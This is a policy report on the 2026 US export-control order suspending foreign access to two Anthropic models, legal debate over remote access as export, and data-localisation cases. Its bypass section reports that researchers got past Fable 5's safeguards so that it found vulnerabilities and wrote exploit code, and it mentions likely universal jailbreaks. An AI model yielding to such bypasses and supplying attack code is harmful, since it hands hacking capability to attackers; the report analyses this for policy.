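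American export rules control chips but no longer have a matching category for model weights. The Biden administration created one, code 4E091, in a January 2025 rule that BIS never enforced. The November 2026 rule removed it, according to Morrison Foerster, even as it extended the chip controls to people who use chips from abroad. A data centre in Jakarta now needs a licence before a Chinese company can rent a large number of its Nvidia chips, but no equivalent entry in the control list covers the weights of a model trained on those chips.

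## The 2026 US order on foreign access to two Claude models

In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to a hosted model for eighteen days. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the general public on 9 June, and Mythos 5 to a small number of partners for defensive security work. They were the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Lutnick told him the company would need a licence before giving any "foreign person" access to either model, anywhere in the world, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic didn't comply.

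The order covered foreign nationals wherever they lived, including in the United States, so Anthropic could not comply by leaving a particular place, as developers often can with rules about location. It switched both models off for everyone that evening, including Americans. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

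### Why Americans lost access too

Under US export law, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. Lawyers call this a deemed export, and Lutnick's letter expressly covered it. A German engineer in Anthropic's San Francisco office therefore needed a licence, just as a customer in Munich did.

Under the export rules, permanent residents and people with certain kinds of refugee protection don't count as foreign persons, even if they hold foreign passports. An Indian citizen with a green card could lawfully have kept using Fable 5, but a colleague in the same office on a work visa could not. A geofence around the United States would have admitted both of them, and a passport check would have refused both.

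The order still depended partly on the user's location, because the letter also required a licence for exports "to any destination worldwide". On its face, that covers an American citizen using the model in Paris. The only users the order clearly did not cover were citizens, permanent residents and protected refugees inside the United States.

Anthropic might have been able to check individual subscribers within a few weeks, but business customers were harder to check. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that the restriction could extend to any internal tool or automated agent that sent requests to the models. If a Boston company built Fable 5 into a program for 200 employees, Anthropic would see the company's account but not a Canadian contractor using the program. The company would have to check its own staff and control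 who could use the program.

### The bypass behind the order

Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Officials feared that foreign military or intelligence services could use such a bypass to gain the hacking abilities that Anthropic had reserved for Mythos 5's vetted users.

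The White House checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency and felt it had "proof", according to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a repost of Politico's account. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Amodei asked for more time and information but didn't commit to withdrawing it. Bracy reports in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that a senior official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

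A source close to Anthropic gives a different account of that day in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The source says that the first call included no details, only a request to pull Fable 5 within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

Anthropic also disputed how much the bypass had revealed. It repeated the work with other models, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. In an open letter that Bracy quotes, nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also described Anthropic's models as good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good".

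Fox Business gave a much more serious account, reporting that Amazon and five other companies had opened up the stronger model's full hacking abilities. The government has published no evidence for this. Anthropic's account is better documented, although Anthropic is the company with the most to lose.

Even if Anthropic is right about Amazon's bypass, officials could reasonably worry about future ones. Outsiders had got past the safeguards within three days of release. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that someone would likely find a universal jailbreak eventually, meaning a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. The company relied on monitoring to catch whatever got through.

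Restricting foreigners is an odd remedy for a bypass, though, since criminals in the US can use the same one. Export law probably explains the choice, because it lets the Commerce Department control what leaves the country or reaches foreigners but gives it no general power to recall software from Americans. Because Anthropic couldn't distinguish foreign users from Americans, the order still led to the complete withdrawal that officials had asked for earlier that day. It isn't clear whether they expected that.

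### What changed before the withdrawal

On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the exemption didn't mention Fable 5. For a few days, selected American organisations could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, while Fable 5 remained unavailable to the public. The government evidently trusted vetted users more than the safeguards. The exemption also made the order workable, because Anthropic could check an organisation against a list without asking for each employee's nationality.

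The Commerce Department withdrew the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also flags harmless coding work more often, and that work then goes to Opus 4.8. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic has reported their view accurately, it weakens the case for the original order.

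Anthropic also promised to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to a letter seen by Reuters (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed. Fox Business reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

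The promises resemble the safety obligations in California's law, but no legislature wrote them, and the obvious penalty for breaking them is another order. They also apply regardless of nationality. The new classifier screens requests from Boston and Munich the same way, so a restriction on foreigners ended up changing the safeguards for everyone.

### Whether using a model remotely is an export

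Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop American companies supplying chips or chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. But a letter covering every foreign national in the world was unprecedented.

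The procedure is quick because few people have to agree. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and didn't need one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but they don't have to approve these letters, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

The letter gave two legal grounds:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
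- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

The licence requirement makes sense only if the model is an item that export law covers and giving someone access to it is an export. Mayer Brown calls the government's position novel on both points. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter didn't identify that item. The Biden administration's unenforced 2025 rule covered a model's weights, but not the model as such.

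BIS had addressed remote access in advisory opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014. It consistently held that a foreigner's use of software on a remote server is not an export, provided that no technology or source code is transferred. For example, someone in Munich who sends Fable 5 a question gets an answer, but the weights stay on the server. The three opinions were still on the BIS website when Mayer Brown wrote at the end of June, and companies throughout the cloud industry had relied on them.

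The government could reply that the models' answers matter more than the software. If a model sends working attack code to Munich, something dangerous has crossed the border. Mayer Brown allows for a similar, narrower reading of the letter, in which BIS was concerned with the models' offensive outputs and was not claiming authority over AI models in general. That argument would support controls on some answers, but it is harder to use it to justify a ban on using Fable 5 to summarise a contract.

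The military-intelligence ground has a similar problem. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services. But the regulation is tied to specific countries, while the order applied to foreign nationals regardless of their country or occupation.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would settle part of the argument by extending the 2018 Act to cases where a foreign person reaches a controlled item through a network connection, such as the internet. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, and the Senate hasn't passed it.

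Mayer Brown treats the bill as evidence that BIS does not already have this power, since Congress would otherwise have no need to grant it. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt. The bill also wouldn't resolve every objection to the June order. It covers remote access to items subject to US jurisdiction, so the government would still have to show that a model is such an item.

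In early December Congress was closer to acting on remote access to chips. Senator Dave McCormick, who sponsors the Senate version of the bill, has backed language in another measure, the AI Overwatch Act, aimed at Chinese companies that use advanced chips in overseas data centres. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, agreed on 3 December to attach that measure to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the language has a good chance of becoming law, but it would not resolve whether a chatbot subscription is an export.

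The licence requirement in BIS's November rule on data centres applies to the chips, so BIS doesn't have to call the remote use itself an export. That approach wouldn't work for Fable 5 on an American server, because nobody ships anything to the user.

### A customer goes to court

Legion LegalTech, an American litigation software company, sued the government on 23 June. It had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. Legion asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order and, according to The Next Web (2026), signalled that it would also seek an injunction. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that Legion argued the government had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act, among other laws. This was probably a sensible argument, because the Act shields most decisions made under it from ordinary judicial review.

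A week later the government withdrew the order that Legion wanted vacated. Federal courts normally dismiss a case once there is nothing left to decide, though Legion could argue that the dispute is unresolved because Lutnick may reimpose the controls. There is no known ruling, so the legal theory behind the order appears untested.

### What one letter could and could not reach

Whatever its legal merits, the order worked within hours. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. Washington time and disabled the models that night. The British MP Al Carns complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that researchers, companies and hospitals in the UK had been studying or trying out. The US government could cut off those users through Anthropic, an American company that ran the model itself, without finding them or winning another country's cooperation.

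The shutdown also blocked access through relay services, which can make a user in Beijing look like a customer in Boston, because customers in Boston couldn't use the models either. Unauthorized use of the hosted service presumably fell to about zero, but all legitimate users lost access too.

European politicians called this power a "kill switch" and an argument for building their own AI. Their safety law, the AI Act, lets regulators restrict a model but not compel a foreign developer to keep supplying it. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, told Axios that the administration's readiness to remove America's best models from foreign use so abruptly undermined its own programme for exporting American AI (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026).

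If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, the same letter would have achieved very little, because it could not have recalled copies people had already downloaded. Its legal basis would also have been weaker, because US export rules generally don't cover software that its owner has made freely available to the public. The order had no effect on Kimi K2.7, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot that, in Anthropic's tests, matched everything in Amazon's report.

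### A voluntary process with a threat behind it

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. It set up a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a new frontier model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. Fox Business reported that officials had told Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the first test of the framework.

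Similarly, in late June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request before a wider launch. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal".

At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the executive order's process. That threat makes the process voluntary only in a limited sense. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making policy through private letters to single companies instead of public rules that apply to all companies.

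Kessler expected more rules on frontier releases, but the November rule concerned chips, not access to models. Mayer Brown had suggested a more orderly alternative, in which BIS would identify the technical features of a model that cause concern and publish them in a temporary control category. Developers would then know before a launch whether they needed a licence.

Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a statute to set out the process. It is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for scoring bypasses. The proposed scale covers how much capability a bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it assists, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low for added capability. Officials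 who believed it had opened up all of Mythos 5 would have scored it very differently, so even an agreed scale would need a tester both sides trust.

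## What data-localisation and data-protection cases show

Governments were arguing about how far their laws follow data long before they tried to control access to AI models. Some chose data localisation, a legal requirement to store or process certain data inside a country. Since 2015 Russia has required companies to keep a database of Russian citizens' personal data in Russia, but it lets them send copies abroad under certain conditions. India's central bank went further in 2018 and told payment companies to store payment data only in India, with an exception for the foreign part of international payments.

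Data-localisation laws assume that where data is stored determines who can access it. Suppose a hospital in Lyon keeps patient records in a French data centre run by an American cloud company, whose engineers in India maintain the system.

| Who might reach the records | How | Does storage in France prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| French authorities | Seize the server or give the hospital an order | No, it makes this easier |
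| US authorities | Order the cloud company to hand over the records | No |
| An engineer in India | Log in | No |
| A hacker anywhere | Exploit a flaw in the software | No |
| A foreign police force with no power over the hospital or the cloud company | Seize the server | Yes |

Local storage can also expose people to their own government. In 2018 Apple moved Chinese customers' iCloud data, along with the encryption keys, to China to comply with Chinese law. Before that, Chinese authorities had to go through American courts to get the data.

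### TikTok's remote access from China

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets personal data leave Europe if European standards of protection go with it, so it is not a localisation law. TikTok, owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, told its Irish regulator that it kept European users' data on servers in Singapore and the United States, not in China. But ByteDance employees in China could open the data remotely, and the regulator decided in April 2025 that this access was a transfer to China (Data Protection Commission, 2025).

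The EU has never approved China's privacy protections as adequate, so TikTok had to provide safeguards that kept the data about as well protected as in Europe. It relied on standard contract clauses and extra security measures. In its legal analysis, TikTok conceded that parts of Chinese law, such as the National Intelligence Law, fell short of European standards. But it argued that these laws didn't matter, because Chinese authorities could lawfully demand only data stored in China.

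That defence restates the localisation assumption as a legal argument. The regulator pointed out that when an employee in China opened a record, a computer in China processed it. It found that TikTok had not properly assessed the risk, so it didn't have to prove that any Chinese official had read the data. It fined TikTok €485 million for the transfers and another €45 million because, until December 2022, the privacy policy had neither named China nor mentioned the remote access.

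TikTok's account of where it stored the data also turned out to be wrong. When the Data Protection Commission (2025) announced the fine, it revealed that TikTok had found some European data on servers in China that February and had reported this in April. TikTok said it had since deleted the data, and the regulator opened a second inquiry in July. The first inquiry had lasted more than three and a half years, yet the correction came from TikTok itself, which shows that it can be hard for outsiders to establish where a company keeps its data.

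In June 2026 the Irish High Court rejected most of TikTok's eleven grounds of appeal and upheld both findings against the company, according to *The TikTok decision* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox. The court held that a regulator may rely on a gap in a company's assessment of foreign law without examining that law itself. It is sensible to put the burden on the company, since officials in Dublin would struggle to prove what happens inside China.

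The transfers have continued anyway. The regulator had ordered TikTok to suspend them if it didn't comply within six months, and TikTok asked the court to put that order on hold. In the High Court of Ireland's *2025 IEHC 619* (2025), TikTok claimed that compliance would cost billions of euros, while the regulator pointed to the rights of 159 million monthly users. The court put the order on hold in November 2025. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, it reasoned that the risk to users was limited and temporary, whereas TikTok's losses would be nearly impossible to quantify. The Supreme Court agreed in April 2026.

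In its June judgment, the High Court cancelled the corrective orders and sent that question back to the regulator. The regulator had refused to consider one of TikTok's expert opinions on Chinese law. It also hadn't explained why Project Clover, TikTok's €12 billion programme to store European data in Europe and limit access to it, didn't justify a milder remedy. TikTok can keep sending data to China while the regulator reconsiders (Stanciuc, 2026, *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok's China data-transfer ban*).

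The size of the fine is also unsettled. The High Court upheld the regulator's power to impose one but left the amount to be decided later, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025*. In July the court referred four questions about the GDPR's rules on fines to the EU's Court of Justice, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *High Court granted TikTok leave to challenge EUR 530 million GDPR fine*.

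Such delays are normal in Ireland, where a court has to confirm a data-protection fine before the company owes anything. The regulator has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and companies have paid barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). Much of the rest may become payable once the appeals end.

### Microsoft's emails in Dublin

In December 2013 a judge in New York issued a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails as part of a drug investigation. Microsoft handed over the account information it held in the United States but refused to hand over the emails, which were on a server in Dublin. Its staff in the US could have retrieved them remotely.

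The government argued that the relevant act was Microsoft's disclosure of the emails, which would happen in the United States. Microsoft argued that the search would happen in Ireland, where the emails were stored. A federal appeals court agreed with Microsoft in 2016. It reasoned that the 1986 law behind the warrant protected the privacy of stored messages, and that the government would invade that privacy in Dublin.

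Microsoft chose where to store emails based on the country a customer claimed to live in, and it didn't verify the claim. Under the ruling, a criminal in New York could apparently put emails beyond the reach of an American warrant by claiming to live in Ireland. Google's system split files up and automatically moved the pieces between countries, which made location even less meaningful. In 2017 a judge in Philadelphia declined to follow the Microsoft ruling and ordered Google to hand over data wherever it was stored.

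Congress settled the question in March 2018, while the Microsoft case was before the Supreme Court. Under the CLOUD Act, a communications or cloud provider subject to US jurisdiction must produce customer data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored. The government obtained a new warrant under the Act, and the Supreme Court ended the old case as moot.

Under the CLOUD Act, American police still need a warrant for the contents of emails stored on European servers, and in some cases a provider can object that disclosure would break the law of a country that has an agreement with the United States. The Act doesn't oblige a provider to decrypt data it can't read, so the hospital in Lyon would gain more by encrypting its records and keeping the keys than by choosing a French data centre. In June 2025 a French Senate committee asked a Microsoft France executive, under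 oath, to guarantee that the company would never pass French citizens' data to American authorities without French approval. The executive couldn't guarantee this, but added that such a transfer had never happened.

### What localisation laws have achieved

Localisation spread quickly after the Microsoft dispute began. Cory and Dascoli (2021), in *How Barriers to Cross-Border Data Flows Are Spreading Globally*, counted 67 measures in 35 countries in 2017 and 144 measures in 62 countries in 2021. Evidence that these measures made data safer is much harder to find, because most quantitative research concerns their economic costs.

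*The Costs of Data Localisation* (Bauer, Lee-Makiyama and colleagues, 2014) contains some of the best-known estimates of what localisation costs. It first estimates how much data rules reduce productivity in data-intensive industries, then feeds those losses into a model of world trade. The estimated loss of national income ranged from 0.1 percent in India to 1.7 percent in Vietnam, with 0.4 percent for the EU. These figures are simulated effects of laws that countries had passed or were considering, and they include the effects of other privacy rules as well as localisation. The institute behind the paper also campaigns for free trade. The estimates are good evidence that localisation has an economic cost, but not of its exact size.

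In *Tracing Cross Border Web Tracking*, Iordanou, Smaragdakis and colleagues (2018) followed the connections between web users and the companies that track them for advertising to see where the data goes. They used a browser extension to collect data from 350 volunteers for more than four months, located the trackers' servers, and then applied the method to traffic from four large European internet providers. Most connections crossed a national border, but about 85 percent of those from EU users ended at a server inside the EU.

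The EU had no general localisation law, so companies had presumably put servers near their users for speed. Local storage is therefore hard to attribute to a localisation law. Many of the largest tracking companies are American, so data that never left Europe could still be under American control.

Russia blocked LinkedIn in 2016 for not moving its Russian users' data into the country, as the localisation law required. Facebook and Twitter didn't comply either, and in 2020 a Moscow court fined each of them 4 million roubles, then about $63,000. That was too little to make companies of their size build a data centre in Russia. The law's force came mainly from the threat of blocking, which a state can make wherever the data is stored.

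### Clearview's European fines

Clearview AI, a company based in New York, collects photographs of faces from the public internet and sells police forces a tool for searching them. In May 2022 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), fined Clearview £7.5 million and issued an enforcement notice, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The company had already stopped offering the service to British organisations.

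That withdrawal did not take the company outside the GDPR, which the UK kept after Brexit. The law also covers a foreign company whose processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the territory, even if it sells nothing there. The company's database still contained British faces after it turned away British customers.

The first tribunal to hear Clearview's appeal nevertheless allowed it in October 2023, as 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment* recounts. Clearview's customers were by then foreign police and security bodies, and the tribunal thought British and European data law didn't cover work done for them.

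The Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025) reversed that decision. The judges held that automatically collecting and sorting people's data for possible later use can count as monitoring, even if nobody is watching them. They also rejected the argument based on Clearview's sales to states. As 5 Essex Chambers' *The Data Brief* explains, states have immunity when they exercise sovereign authority, but a private company doesn't acquire that immunity by selling to them.

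The Upper Tribunal sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide whether Clearview had broken the law, so the ruling didn't make Clearview pay. It then let the company appeal on jurisdiction. Rijo (2026) reports in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* that the Court of Appeal scheduled the hearing for 19 to 21 October 2026. Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that Clearview denies monitoring behaviour and argues that an order to delete data could end its business. No judgment is known yet, and more than four years after the fine, the British courts are still deciding whether the regulator had the power to impose it.

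Regulators in the EU have had no more success. Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. France added €5.2 million in 2023 after the company failed to send proof that it had complied. In response to the Dutch fine, Clearview said that it had no office or customers in the EU and that the GDPR didn't apply to it.

The EU fines against Clearview total €95.7 million, and there is no public sign that it has paid any of them. The Dutch regulator said earlier fines didn't seem to have changed the company's conduct, and began looking into whether it could hold the directors personally responsible. In October 2025 noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. Personal liability could work better than another corporate fine, because it is harder for managers to stay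 out of Europe than for the company.

American courts have had more effect, because Clearview could contest claims in its own country but couldn't ignore them. In 2022 it settled a lawsuit under Illinois's biometric privacy law by agreeing to stop selling database access to most private companies across the United States. In 2025 a federal judge approved another settlement, which gave the people in the photographs a stake in the company worth an estimated $51.75 million.

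### DeepSeek's answer to Italy

On 28 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the Chinese AI company DeepSeek what personal data its chatbot collected and where it stored the data. DeepSeek's app disappeared from the Italian app stores the next day. On 30 January the companies behind the chatbot replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante (2025) called the answer "entirely unsatisfactory", ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation.

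DeepSeek's disclaimer failed because it wasn't true in practice. Italians were still using the chatbot on DeepSeek's website, according to datenschutz notizen's *Italian data protection authority bans DeepSeek for Italian market*. The GDPR applies to foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU, whether or not they have an office there. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, also objected that the privacy policy was available only in English. DeepSeek might have had a better case if it had blocked Italian visitors to the website before the Garante asked.

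The order took effect immediately (D'Ottavio, *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing*), but the Garante had no DeepSeek office to visit. Other regulators looked for companies they could reach. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content, after DeepSeek had failed to withdraw it or show that its data transfers to China were lawful. Apple and Google have businesses in Europe to protect, but the report only obliged them to consider removing the app.

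DeepSeek became more cooperative when it wanted to stay in a market. South Korea's privacy regulator raised similar concerns in February 2025. DeepSeek suspended new downloads there, appointed a local representative and admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law. Downloads resumed in late April after it made changes. DeepSeek had denied operating in Italy, but it later made binding commitments to the Italian competition authority about how it would treat users there. In return, the authority closed a separate investigation in January 2026 that had examined whether DeepSeek warned users about false answers.

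The Garante's order did not keep DeepSeek's R1 model out of Italy. DeepSeek had published the model's weights ten days earlier, under a licence with no territorial limit, so anyone in Italy with enough computing power could run a copy without sending data to China. That is a good outcome for a privacy regulator. But if the Garante had been worried about a dangerous capability, blocking the chatbot would not have protected anyone from people who already had the weights.

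### The US rule on selling sensitive data

The US Justice Department's data-security rule, in force since 8 April 2025, restricts transactions that would give China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela access to Americans' sensitive personal data in bulk. Data counts as bulk when it covers more than 100 people for human genomes, 1,000 devices for precise locations, or 10,000 people for health or financial records.

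The rule applies according to who controls the data rather than where it is stored. It covers foreign companies that are at least 50 percent owned by those countries or by businesses based there, even if the company itself is in Singapore. Being able to view data remotely counts as access. A company may give an engineer it employs in Beijing access to a system holding such data only if the company meets federal security requirements, which aim to stop the engineer from reading the data in usable form. TikTok's argument that the server was in another country would not help under this rule.

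Contracts to sell data to other foreign buyers must forbid resale to the listed countries or to people and businesses tied to them, much like the EU's clause against re-exports to Russia. A data broker in Chicago may not sell the location histories of 50,000 phones to a buyer in Shanghai, but it may sell them to an advertising company in Paris if the contract includes this ban. If the broker learns or suspects that the Paris company has broken the ban, it must tell the Justice Department within 14 days.

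The reporting duty gives the government information that it wouldn't get from a purely private contract. But brokers can report only what they know, so the department's guidance expects them to carry out reasonable checks on their buyers. Like the Russia clause, the onward-transfer clause directly binds only the first buyer.

In one of the rule's examples, a company trains a chatbot on Americans' health data and sells subscriptions worldwide, including to people the rule covers. The company knows, or should know, that users can get the chatbot to reproduce the data, so the rule treats selling those people access to the chatbot as giving them access to the data. This is one of the few places where a data law deals directly with what a model can reveal, although it protects only the training data and doesn't restrict the model's other capabilities.

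A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, and civil penalties can reach twice the value of the transaction. Until 8 July 2025, the department held back from civil action against companies making a good-faith effort to comply, and companies did not have to audit restricted transactions or keep records of them until that October. There has not yet been a series of public cases under the rule like the prosecutions over smuggled chips, so it is too early to tell how often companies comply.

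### Control over a model

AI companies often let business customers choose a European data centre. The choice determines where prompts and answers are stored, which may matter for privacy law. It doesn't change who can read the logs, who can weaken the safeguards or who can switch the model off. When Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, a customer using a server in Frankfurt would have lost access along with everyone else.

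To secure a model's weights, it is more useful to know which people and companies have access to them than where the data centre is. Suppose a European developer keeps its weights in Paris on storage rented from an American cloud company. In a criminal investigation, a US warrant under the CLOUD Act could probably compel the cloud company to hand them over if it was able to read them. A rule that only required developers to keep weights in a particular country would also not stop an employee abroad from logging in and copying them.

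Clearview can't escape European data-protection law by refusing European customers, because that law protects the people in its database. The EU's AI Act instead depends on supply to the European market, so regulators can't use the Clearview ruling to impose the Act's duties on a model that nobody supplies there.

Basing jurisdiction on control works only if somebody has control. ByteDance can cut off its engineers' access to European data, and Microsoft can retrieve an email stored in Dublin. DeepSeek cannot cut off access to copies of R1 that people have already downloaded, or retrieve them.

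Most leading American developers are easier to reach than Clearview because they have companies, staff and paying customers in Europe. If the AI Office fined one of them, it could pursue local assets, and the developer would have a European business to protect. But TikTok has an Irish company, and it was still sending data to China more than a year after the regulator ordered it to stop. If a model had a dangerous capability, restricting it after a delay that long could be too late to do any good.

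## When leaving a market pays and which rules change that

A developer deciding whether to exclude a territory weighs the cost of obeying its rules against the profit it would lose by leaving. If the developer can still earn money there through intermediaries, it loses less, which can make leaving worthwhile.

### A formula for leaving

The formula below is only an illustration and uses invented amounts. Suppose a developer makes a yearly profit of *P* in a territory before paying for compliance with its safety law. Compliance costs *C* a year. The developer also expects penalties to average *E* a year, which is the chance of a fine multiplied by its size. If it leaves, it keeps a share *k* of the profit through intermediaries, such as foreign companies that build its model into products and sell them there. Leaving pays when

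*C* + *E* > (1 − *k*) × *P*

With a profit of $200 million and combined costs of $60 million, the result depends on *k*:

| Share of profit kept (*k*) | Profit given up | Costs saved | Result of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $200 million | $60 million | Loses $140 million |
| 0.5 | $100 million | $60 million | Loses $40 million |
| 0.7 | $60 million | $60 million | Breaks even |
| 0.8 | $40 million | $60 million | Gains $20 million |

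Compliance costs are uncertain enough to change whether leaving a market pays. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites one estimate of up to €400,000 for making an AI system or model comply with the EU's AI Act, and another of up to 17 percent on top of development costs. The first would hardly matter against a profit of $200 million. The second would add up to about $60 million to a development budget of $350 million. Both estimates are too general to determine whether leaving pays for a frontier model.

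Leaving also saves much less if another jurisdiction already requires the same safety work. Suppose $45 million of the $60 million pays for evaluations and security that the developer must carry out in California anyway. Leaving then saves only $15 million, and even at *k* = 0.8 the developer loses $25 million by leaving. Leaving pays only if the developer keeps more than 92.5 percent of its profit.

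Some developers want to do safety work whatever the law requires. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators and for an antitrust waiver that would let companies coordinate on safety. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, points out that Europe had put much of this into law a year earlier. A developer that follows Amodei's advice would avoid little safety work by leaving the EU. It would mainly avoid requirements specific to Europe, such as the AI Act's copyright policy.

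The formula also overstates the gain from exclusion because it assumes that the exclusion is legally effective. The European Commission can now fine a developer with a turnover of $2 billion up to $60 million. If there is a 40 percent chance that the Commission rejects the exclusion and imposes that fine, the expected fine is $24 million, which exceeds the $20 million gain at *k* = 0.8. Leaving is profitable when *k* is high, but a developer that still collects most of its European profit will find it harder to argue that it supplies nobody in Europe.

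### The Brussels effect

The opposite view is that companies rarely leave a large market and instead apply its strictest rules everywhere. The law professor Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. As *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) summarises the theory, companies that fear losing the EU market often adopt European rules in advance, even where those rules have no legal force.

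The effect can later spread from companies to governments. *EU Digital Regulation and Guatemala* (2025) gives the example of Guatemalan companies that follow the EU's AI rules to export to Europe, which is a *de facto* Brussels effect. Having paid for compliance, they may lobby their own government to impose the same rules on their competitors, and the effect becomes *de jure* if the government does so.

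Under the formula, companies will stay when *P* is large and *k* is small. Whether they then apply European rules elsewhere depends on the cost of running separate versions. A developer has to test a model's hacking abilities and secure its weights only once for all countries, but it can switch off an image feature in one country quite cheaply. The Brussels effect should therefore be stronger for evaluation and security than for individual product features.

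GovAI's release data partly support this view. They cover 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of these releases in the EU and 7 percent in the UK, relative to the US. The low rates are good evidence that companies don't lightly leave a big market, but they don't show whether companies gave Americans the benefit of European rules.

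The arbitrage view fits Meta better. Meta delayed or withheld about 26 percent of its releases in the EU and 15 percent in the UK, more than any other company in the data. It gave away the weights of its Llama models, so it presumably earned little directly from European downloads and gave up little by withholding the models there. Delays became less common over time, and GovAI suggests this may be partly because AI companies became more commercial and had more to gain from selling everywhere.

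European rules can also reach companies through their customers. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), which draws on evidence from four African countries, separates direct legal duties from three other kinds of exposure: contract terms, evidence of good AI governance that European buyers expect, and attention from supervisors or the public. A software company in Nairobi might have to accept an audit clause to sell to a German bank even if the Act doesn't apply. This pressure works only on companies that want European business, so a frontier developer that has given up selling in Europe can ignore it.

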